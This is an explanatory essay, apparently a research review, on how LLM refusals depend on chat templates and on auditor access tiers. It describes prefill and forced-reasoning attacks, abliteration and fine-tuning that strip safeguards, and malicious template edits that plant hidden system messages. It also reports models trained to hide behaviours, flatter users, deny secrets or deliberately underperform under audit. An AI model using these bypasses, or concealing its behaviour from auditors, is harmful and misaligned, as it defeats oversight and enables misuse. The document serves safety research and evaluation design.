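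On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, it applies to all accounts. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among them. Anthropic's developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, adds that whether a thinking block can be used also depends on the model and, for some models, the account. The server drops blocks sent to a model or account that can't use them, without returning an error.

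The check also interferes with ordinary programs. Many agents shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary, and others insert reminders or change the available tools midway. Anthropic now offers its own versions of these operations that leave the reasoning valid.

Anthropic doesn't present any of this as a way to strengthen refusals, and it probably helps little with that. The check protects only the text before a genuine thinking block. A caller can still prefill full turns by starting a new conversation with invented assistant turns and no thinking blocks, which leaves the server nothing to compare. The guide also explains how to add a turn written by another company's model, which a developer might need when switching between providers.

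Two related restrictions may do more for refusal. Because the server encrypts the reasoning, callers presumably can't write a valid thinking block, which would rule out the forced reasoning that worked on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. Callers also can't turn reasoning off on several recent Claude models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. This could help because skipping the reasoning greatly increased harmful answers on GPT-OSS 120B, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was more likely to comply with harmful requests when extended thinking was off. These benefits are also inferences, since Anthropic hasn't published a test of how either restriction affects refusal.

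### Conversations kept on the server

A server could prevent callers from inventing earlier messages by keeping the only copy of the conversation. Anthropic introduced a feature close to this, called message threads, in beta on 2 November 2026. The server stores the conversation, and the caller sends only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and the server deletes it within an hour of its last use.

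The stated purpose of threads is to make requests smaller and replies start sooner. Threads are optional, so an attacker can still send a full list of messages with invented turns. A provider that required threads and accepted only user messages could also end full-turn prefills. These restrictions would be a serious drawback for developers, who could no longer move a conversation from another provider, edit a mistaken reply or show the model sample answers as earlier turns.

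### Classifiers around the model

Restrictions on input reduce the chance that a model will comply with a prohibited request. A classifier, a separate model that looks for prohibited content, can block the answer even if the model complies. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it. Neither depends on the chat template, and they can check a prefill or an invented turn along with the rest of the text.

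Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights, shows how much a company may rely on classifiers. Mythos 5 is available only to selected partners, while Fable 5 is open to everyone because it has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of advanced AI models. When one of these detects a prohibited topic in Anthropic's apps, the app notifies the user and an older model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. On the API, the request is refused unless the developer has chosen a fallback model. Anthropic reports that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult but possible.

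The probability that a harmful answer gets through on one try is

P(harm) = P(comply) × P(missed | comply)

where the last factor is the chance that the classifiers miss a harmful answer. In the earlier toy example, a prefill raised the chance of compliance from about 1% to 90%. If the classifiers miss 2% of harmful answers, the prefilled attack succeeds 1.8% of the time. Over 115 independent tries, however, the chance of at least one success is about 88%. Real tries aren't independent, and a provider can ban an account that keeps setting off its classifiers. The example still shows why a good classifier doesn't make it pointless to block prefills. At a compliance rate of 0.9%, the same classifiers would hold the figure to about 2%.

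Classifiers protect only the topics they cover, and they also block harmless requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz gives a rough estimate that 5% of a typical user's queries trigger them. He thinks this is acceptable because those users still get an answer from a good older model. To use Fable 5, customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

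Anthropic first tried to reduce false alarms by hiding one of the safeguards. Fable 5 would have given less effective help with requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an angry reaction, it reversed the decision within 48 hours and made the safeguard visible, so that flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. It warned that this would cause more false alarms, because attackers can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, and withstanding that probing requires flagging a wider range of requests. Mowshowitz agrees with that reasoning but thinks the hidden version was worse, because every customer who got an odd result would have wondered whether the safeguard had weakened the answer.

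## What template dependence means for releasing model weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, its classifiers and blocks on prefill stay on its servers. Anyone who downloads the model can write the start of every reply or drop the template altogether, and the company can't recall the copy. The usual argument is that template dependence still hardly matters for open-weight models, because people who hold the weights have better ways to stop a model from refusing.

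Let F be what an attacker gains by exploiting the format, after subtracting the cost in money, effort and quality, and let A be the gain from the best alternative. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the format weakness adds

max(F, A) − A

which is zero whenever A is at least as large as F. Suppose that abliteration is worth 10 to someone and a prefill is worth 8. Fixing the prefill weakness costs this person nothing. Someone who can't edit the model, and whose best alternative is worth 3, loses 5. The argument therefore has to be checked for different kinds of attacker.

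### Fine-tuning and abliteration

The simplest alternative is to train the model a little more on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used only 51 such pairs on chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but with up to 95% once their safeguards were removed.

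Abliteration needs no training. If r is the model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the edit replaces every weight matrix W that writes to the model's internal state with

W′ = W − rrᵀW

The new matrix's output has no component along r for any input, so the model loses the signal that normally leads to a refusal.

Both methods let the attacker use the model in its normal format. This is a large advantage over dropping the template, which made Gemma 4 31B produce mostly gibberish, and over skipping the reasoning stage, which made GPT-OSS 120B much less accurate.

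The methods differ in how well they preserve the model's ability. On harmless trivia questions, a judge model rated the fine-tuned Llama models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses for larger models. Abliteration barely changed the ratings. The loss from fine-tuning probably comes from the recipe, since OpenAI used reinforcement learning to bring gpt-oss's refusal rate close to 0% while maintaining its scores on hard science questions. On gpt-oss-120b, however, a judge preferred prefilled answers to abliterated ones, so abliteration isn't always the better choice.

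### Cost and skill

Editing a large model takes a lot of hardware. FAR.AI's toolkit can handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a server with eight H100 chips. The researchers couldn't abliterate the 405-billion-parameter Llama on their server, and had to write separate code to fine-tune a compressed version. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*. At two bytes per parameter, a 300-billion-parameter model takes up 600 gigabytes and Kimi K3 would take up 5,600.

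But only one person has to do the editing. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, and downloading one takes less skill than designing a good prefill. Running such a large model still costs money, but running the original and prefilling it costs the same.

Neither method is much needed with some open models. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result agrees with SaferAI's.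 Making refusal less dependent on the template would do little for a model that seldom refuses even when the template is used.

### People who use a host

The argument is weaker for people who use open models through a hosting company. They usually can't edit the weights, but they may have prefill or raw completion access. On the hosted DeepSeek V4 Flash, a generic opening combined with forced reasoning succeeded on 65% of harmful requests. For these customers, F may be much larger than A.

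Hosts can therefore reduce misuse by blocking prefill and adding classifiers, even though the same weights are public. This protection is limited because a customer can move to a more permissive host or rent a server and run an edited copy. Both take more effort than adding a sentence to a request, and renting enough hardware for a model of Kimi K3's size is expensive. This makes format restrictions on open models most useful against casual misuse of models that are too large to run at home.

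### The safety gap

If attackers can remove refusals, a developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without them. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between the released model and the same model without safeguards the safety gap. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as

E = a × c

where a is its accuracy on questions about a dangerous field and c is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is E after the safeguards are removed minus E before.

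The toolkit measures accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but test knowledge related to hazardous topics. It compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as its first token, so it gets an answer even from a model that would otherwise refuse. To measure compliance, it uses the StrongREJECT judge to score the model's responses to a separate set of 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

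On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter one, and removing the safeguards barely changed these scores. Suppose compliance rises from 5% to 95% on both models. These figures are the study's rough extremes, not measurements of these two models.

| Model | Accuracy | E before | E after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
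| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Llama, 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The two models look about equally safe as released, but the larger one has a much wider gap because it knows more. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both families. The main exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which complied fairly often even with its safeguards in place.

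E is a crude measure. A model that guessed at random would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right, so it would score 0.25 if it complied with every request. The formula also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones. E is more useful for comparing versions of a model than for judging how much anyone could do with one.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version an attacker could make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. The assumed attacker has expertise in reinforcement learning, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but lacks the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

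They first trained the 120-billion-parameter model to stop refusing. For biology, they then trained it on expert material and taught it to use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

One biology test shows why OpenAI measured capability instead of refusal. The test requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. The fine-tuned version scored above the experts. A refusal test would have given the released model a perfect score without measuring its knowledge. The worst-case result would also have been much the same if the original refusals had worked in every format, since the first step of fine-tuning was to remove them.

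The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Further training helped little, and no version solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The model mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches.

The fine-tuned model scored below o3, an OpenAI model already available through an API, on nearly every internal test. On biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal. OpenAI had classified o3 as below its "High" capability threshold, which in biology is the ability to meaningfully help novices create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach that threshold either.

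OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what other open models could already do, and found a small increase in biology. It didn't fine-tune those other models, so the comparison probably overstates the increase. The larger problem is that small increases accumulate. If every new open model were 5% more capable than the last, each release would look harmless by this standard, but the tenth would be 63% more capable than the starting point. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend judging absolute risk too.

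### How far open models trail closed ones

The gpt-oss results are now old. Fasano and colleagues found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyber exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected cyber defenders about five months earlier. The research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each (summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

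*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in general ability by taking an open model's score on a combined index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures exclude unreleased closed models.

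The gap in cybersecurity seems to be wider. Barry bases Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months on GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute tested the slightly older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on those with private questions.

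These estimates also suggest that restricting the format of a closed model has limited benefit for a company. Blocking prefill on Claude may keep a dangerous ability from attackers, but if the gap stays this size, a downloadable model with a similar ability will be available within about a year. Defenders can still use the delay to find and fix weaknesses first.

### Removing knowledge before training

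A developer who can't stop people from removing refusals can try to release a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by filtering biology material out of the pretraining data. Their full filter has two stages:

1. Software searches each document for terms on a blocklist and keeps any document with fewer than two of them.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that seem to contain the unwanted knowledge.

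A stricter version skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist catches, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on the biology questions in WMDP but about as well on unrelated tests. The researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models remained resistant to this after 10,000 training steps, while earlier defences had failed within a few hundred.

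They also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful material. It worked well at first but quickly failed when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not weaken the effect of filtering on the other models.

This protection doesn't depend on a template. The models had no chat training, so the gaps in their knowledge weren't tied to a conversation format. A prefill might get such a model to attempt a dangerous answer, but the model would still have to guess the missing facts.

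Data filtering has several limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information. Filtering also doesn't seem to work against general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harm, which don't depend on a small set of facts. 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a large obstacle, since the attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing time, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

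The filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model without that cut. Filtering is probably even harder for cybersecurity, because writing an exploit takes the same programming skill that makes a model useful.

### Does releasing the base model add risk?

Developers often publish a base model, which has had no safety training, alongside the chat version. This probably adds little to what attackers can do, because they can already remove the chat model's refusals and keep everything else that post-training provides, including the ability to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Someone who starts from the base model has to teach it these skills or manage without them. With five tries and no prefill, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers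 to 42.5% of requests, well below what an attacker can get from many abliterated chat models.

The exception is a chat model with safeguards that are hard to remove. If a developer protected the chat model with circuit breaking or a better successor, an attacker could avoid the protection by starting from the base model. Filtering pretraining data doesn't have this problem because it leaves the base and chat models with the same gaps in knowledge. No published study appears to have compared what the same attacker could achieve with and without the base model, so the size of the added risk is unknown.

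### When the format breaks by accident

Template dependence matters more to people who don't want to remove a model's safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data, weakens its refusals without noticing, and then publishes it or offers it through an API. Users may then be able to misuse the model without any attack.

The choice of template can affect how much safety a model loses during fine-tuning. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied chat models fine-tuned on harmless tasks such as school mathematics. The models lost less of their safety when the researchers left the safety instructions out of the fine-tuning prompts and added them back at deployment. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning changes behaviour most in the format it uses, so deploying the model with a somewhat different format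 preserves more of the original training. The models in the study are now old, and the best format may differ for current ones.

A server can also apply the wrong template to a model whose weights are untouched. Some of these mistakes are easy to spot. Leaving out the template for Gemma 4 31B, for example, would visibly break most replies. The more dangerous mistakes leave the model fluent, such as the extra space that raised the attack success rate on Vicuna from 3% to 100%. A developer who checked only the quality of ordinary answers could easily miss them.

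Someone could also cause such a failure on purpose. Open models usually come with the template in a separate file or in the tokenizer's settings, written as a short program that builds the model's input string. An altered template could add a hidden system message or the beginning of a reply, perhaps only when the user's message contained a certain word. The weights would be identical to the original, so checking the weight files would reveal nothing wrong. The victims would be the people who downloaded the altered copy, and their customers. Comparing the template with the developer's version would catch the change, as would logging the exact string that reaches the model.

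### What developers have to test

Most developers' published tests cover only the model as released. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta reported assessing Llama for chemical, biological and nuclear risks but gave no methods or results. Alibaba published a short test of how often Qwen2.5 complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for R1. None of the three appeared to have tested its model with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss sets a higher standard, under which developers should test the modifications an attacker could feasibly make, including fine-tuning.

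The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to OpenAI's standard. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to models that the EU considers a systemic risk. Developers who sign it agree to test what a realistic attacker could get from a model and to use safeguards that withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. Developers of open-weight models would find it hard to meet these commitments with refusal training alone.

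Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that the United States considered going further in the summer of 2026, when Washington "debated a ban and declined it". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the record so far weakens the case for a ban, since no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, as Blanco reports. But a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

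Worst-case tests are the right basis for deciding whether to release a model's weights, but they don't cover accidental failures. A developer could easily test for these failures by running harmful requests through the most common server programs, both with the correct template and with small errors in it, and then publish the refusal rates.

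## Completion access for researchers and auditors

Developers can run these tests on their own models. Outsiders testing a closed model depend on the interface its developer provides, and Anthropic and OpenAI no longer let customers prefill their newest models or send them raw strings. These restrictions hinder attackers, but they also stop outside researchers from repeating most template and prefill experiments.

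### Structured access

One option is to give different people different interfaces. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that a developer can let people use a model without giving them what they need to copy or alter it. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls limit who may use the model, for what purpose and with which features. Some are part of the software, such as refusal training, and others are procedures, such as vetting. A developer worried about medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want a diagnosis tool. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from undoing these limits, mainly by keeping the weights on the developer's servers.

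Holding back part of a release works much less well. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. As Shevlane points out, users could find substitute code online and complete the system.

Shevlane's main example of structured access is OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached over the internet. GPT-3 was a base model at launch, so those users had raw completion access. Structured access is therefore compatible with completion access. A developer that knows who its users are can be less strict about what they send.

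### What auditors ask for

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted access by what an auditor can see.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and outputs | Test sets and hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by that information |
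| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Stronger automated attacks, study of the model's internals, a search for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, internal test results | Better-aimed tests, tracing a fault to its cause |

An auditor can prove by sending queries that a model sometimes fails, but not that it never does. Casper and colleagues add that a black-box auditor can't study a system's filters separately from its model. On Amazon's Bedrock, for example, an auditor who only counted harmful replies to prefills would have given DeepSeek-R1 a perfect score that was due to the server rather than the model.

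*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access, works on any kind of model and shows how the system would behave in practice. The disagreement is small, since the minimum for an informative audit can still be too little for a dangerous model.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) reviewed 66 safety papers and found that 32 studied models that the researchers or their employers had built, 22 studied open models, and only six relied on an API alone. In 12 interviews, seven researchers, all based at universities, said that the access they could get largely determined which projects they pursued. The paper recommends a research API that gives trusted users token probabilities, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning,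 model versions that stay available, and families of related models. If a family included the base model, researchers could use it as the control that most template studies lack.

None of these schemes has a separate place for prefill or raw completion. Bucknall and Trager distinguish users by whether they can see token probabilities, but not by whether they can write the template. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes switching off safety classifiers and reading the model's raw reasoning among its black-box methods, but neither prefill nor raw completion. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) counts prefill and raw completion as black-box because the auditor still only sends and reads tokens. Two auditors can therefore both report black-box access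 when only one of them could write the whole string.

### Searching for what a model conceals

A model that has learned to hide something as the assistant may still reveal it when continuing another kind of text. Besides using prefill and raw completion, auditors can sample the user's turn. To do this, they end the input with b ⊕ r₁ instead of b ⊕ r₂, in the notation of the six-part string, and the model writes the next message as the user.

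Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret while denying that they had it. One model gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender, another followed an instruction written in a simple text encoding, and a third gave hints about a secret word. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, guessed the secret. When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefill and user-turn sampling raised the auditor's success rate above 90% for the gender and the encoded instruction. Both methods did poorly on the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that English token. Asking for the word in another language helped.

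The guessing was fairly easy, because the auditor had only two genders to choose from and was scored on the best of its five guesses at the instruction.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and each trained not to confess it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

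| Tool added to ordinary chat | Agent writes its own inputs | Helper model writes many inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | Not tested |
| Raw completion | About 35% | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling | About 35% | 53.2% |
| Prefill | About 35% | 51.6% |

Access alone did not help this agent. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw completion, the agent never used it, and its prefills often contained words that the model would probably have written anyway. The tools became useful once a helper model supplied varied inputs. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't have the helper write ordinary chat messages, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from leaving the assistant's turn and how much from trying more inputs.

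The gain also depended on how the models had learned the behaviour. Half had learned it from documents describing it, and on these the helper's raw completions succeeded 82.6% to 86.6% of the time, possibly because raw completion resembles the format of their training. The other half had learned it from example conversations. On the models in this half with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

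In one case, a model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When the model wrote user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated staff of different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker training against confession.

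User-turn sampling comes from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues write that three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a model that had learned to exploit its reward. That count doesn't show what completion access contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a later game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

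In both benchmarks, the best sampling methods beat the tools that read a model's internal states. This weakens the argument that auditors need white-box access to find secrets, at least for secrets that researchers planted by brief fine-tuning.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese open-weight models that censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, rather than models with planted secrets. The researchers asked 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Raw completion was among the best methods on two Qwen3 models. It also worked on DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, whose average honesty scores had been below 30 out of 100.

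The raw text imitated a report in which a censored AI had given the official answer and an unbiased one was about to reply. This both removed the template and indicated what sort of answer to write, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. On the three large models, an ordinary conversation containing 16 earlier truthful answers worked about as well. Auditors can already do this through a messages API that accepts earlier assistant turns, so they may not always need completion access. User-turn sampling made the Qwen3 models less honest than their default. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's question and then gave its normal censored answer.

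### When a model notices the prefill

Auditors also use prefills to put a model in a situation it would rarely reach by itself, such as the middle of an act of sabotage. The result is hard to interpret if the model can detect that someone else wrote its earlier words. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, tested whether models can detect this.

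They started with 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and kept it only if the answer never changed. Then they inserted text that favoured one of the two options in one of these places:

- **The reasoning:** the start of a chain of thought, cut off in mid-sentence.
- **The answer:** roughly the first 25 words of the reply, also cut off.
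- **An earlier turn:** a complete invented reply, after which the user asks for one final answer.

Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, says that some of its earlier text wasn't its own. Resistance means that its final choice moves away from the option the inserted text favours, whether or not it reports anything odd. To score detection, the researchers used balanced accuracy:

(share of inserted text flagged + share of genuine text accepted) / 2

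When the inserted text opposed its usual choice, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of reasoning insertions and never flagged genuine text, for a score of 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It resisted 48.6% of the same insertions. Four of the eight models in this test almost never flagged anything.

Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

| Where the inserted text went | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it without flagging it |
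|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Across all eight models, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

Detection and resistance also depend on different cues. To test the effect of style, the researchers had other models reword the inserted text while keeping its argument. This multiplied the odds of detection, p / (1 − p), by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For an insertion with a 10% chance of detection, odds 4.7 times higher mean a chance of about 34%. The rewording made no difference to detection by Gemini 3 Flash and had no consistent effect on resistance in any group of models.

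Resistance depended mostly on whether the prefilled text argued against the model's usual choice, which multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32.4. This is partly expected, because a model that prefers indie games is unlikely to resist text that praises them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish awareness of a prefill from a stable preference.

Models also detect some insertions because the text was inserted clumsily. On closed models, the researchers had to put the false reasoning in a visible block. When Opus 4.5 explained its verdicts on these cases, it mentioned an odd structure 97% of the time. In another test, evaluation software had added hidden tags to some messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing the text.

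Detection also depends on how the model is prompted. When allowed to reason before answering, Opus 4.5 detected about 95% of reasoning insertions that opposed its preference. Warning it about prefills raised resistance by 17 to 45 points. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) similarly warns Llama-3.1-70B that there is a 50% chance that someone else wrote the beginning of its response. Such tests measure what a model can notice when prompted to look, which may be far more than it notices in an ordinary evaluation.

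### How awareness distorts an evaluation

Suppose that a model would continue its own misconduct 50% of the time but never continues misconduct that it recognises as someone else's. If it recognises a share a of the prefilled transcripts, evaluators will measure

(1 − a) × 0.50

With a = 0.88, they would measure 6% and might conclude that the model is much safer than it is.

The 50% is invented, but the 88% is how often Opus 4.5 disowned earlier misconduct in transcripts that the researchers had written for it. The 88% is probably too high an estimate of a, because the model might disown any bad behaviour, including its own, and Wang and colleagues had no genuine misconduct by Opus 4.5 to use as a control. Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful coding work, so a denial can be weak evidence of recognition.

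A further test replaced single replies in ordinary conversations. When asked to rate how likely a reply was to have been tampered with, Opus 4.6 rated a replaced reply above an original one about 80% of the time (chance is 50%). But when models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. A model that doesn't mention a replacement may still have noticed it, since Opus 4.5 often resisted without flagging anything. Evaluators who use prefills should therefore measure detection and resistance separately, as Wang and colleagues recommend, and check their transcripts for stray formatting.

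### Access tiers in late 2026

Developers already offer different levels of access to different users.

| Tier | Who gets in | What the user can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Public API, such as Claude Fable 5.2 | Customers in general | Messages and invented earlier turns, but not the start of the reply |
| Restricted model, such as Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that Anthropic has approved | Messages, under the same check on text that precedes Claude's reasoning |
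| Testing with safeguards off | Evaluators chosen by the developer | Can include switching off classifiers or using a version without refusal training |

Approval for a restricted model loosens limits on content more than limits on format. Mythos 5 lacked Fable 5's extra classifiers but still rejected prefill. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, separates access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity defenders. Rejecting prefill makes sense for defenders, who want the model's full abilities and have little use for prefill, but an evaluator may need to write any part of the string.

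Insiders also keep abilities that outsiders lose, such as prefill on Opus 4.6. The essay *Model access for third-parties* calls such differences a model access gap and makes closing it a priority for outside safety researchers.

Time also limits outside evaluations. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of them, according to Charnock and colleagues, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

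Logging affects customers and auditors differently. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which helps it investigate misuse. For auditors, Charnock and colleagues suggest audit trails that record who connected and what they did. The developer can also see in a full log which tests an auditor ran, and Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows this could fix the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

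### Permission and risk

When outside researchers need a developer's permission, the developer can withdraw it from them and from anyone who wants to check their results. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider, and only 23 reliably continued a prefill. Opus 4.5 was one of the last Claude models to accept prefills, so outsiders can't repeat the reasoning and answer insertions on later models. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that companies provide stable model versions and legal protection for researchers, and that governments set up an access programme with an independent mediator. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests special logins for researchers and says a neutral third party could decide which uses of a model to permit.

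Wider access also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a model without refusal training to help with a cyberattack. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and people who audit several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Distillation is a particular problem because auditors want to read the model's reasoning, which could be used to train another model.

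These risks come from different features, so a developer can accept some and reject others. Raw completion and prefill return only text, which exposes little more of the architecture than ordinary chat does. Their main added risk is that the model will comply with harmful requests, which output classifiers can reduce. Secrecy agreements and temporary accounts can limit leaks by auditors. Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk to roughly what a developer already accepts from its own employees.

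### A possible design

A developer could combine these ideas in four tiers:

| Tier | Access | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Messages without prefill | Classifiers on |
| Research | Adds prefill, user-turn sampling and raw completion on a fixed version of the model | Vetted users, classifiers on, logging |
| Audit | Adds the base model, a version without refusal training and token probabilities, for at least 20 business days | Contracts, temporary accounts, logs held by a third party |
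| On-site | Adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Weights stay on the developer's machines |

Suppose a researcher suspects a model of favouring its maker's staff. In the public tier, the model denies it. In the research tier, the researcher samples user turns and notices that many of the invented users work for the company. Back in the public tier, the researcher sends pairs of messages that differ only in where the user works. If the answers differ, anyone with an account can repeat the test. Because the researcher uses completion access only to form the hypothesis and confirms it in ordinary chat, the finding doesn't depend on how the model behaves outside its template or whether it detected a prefill.

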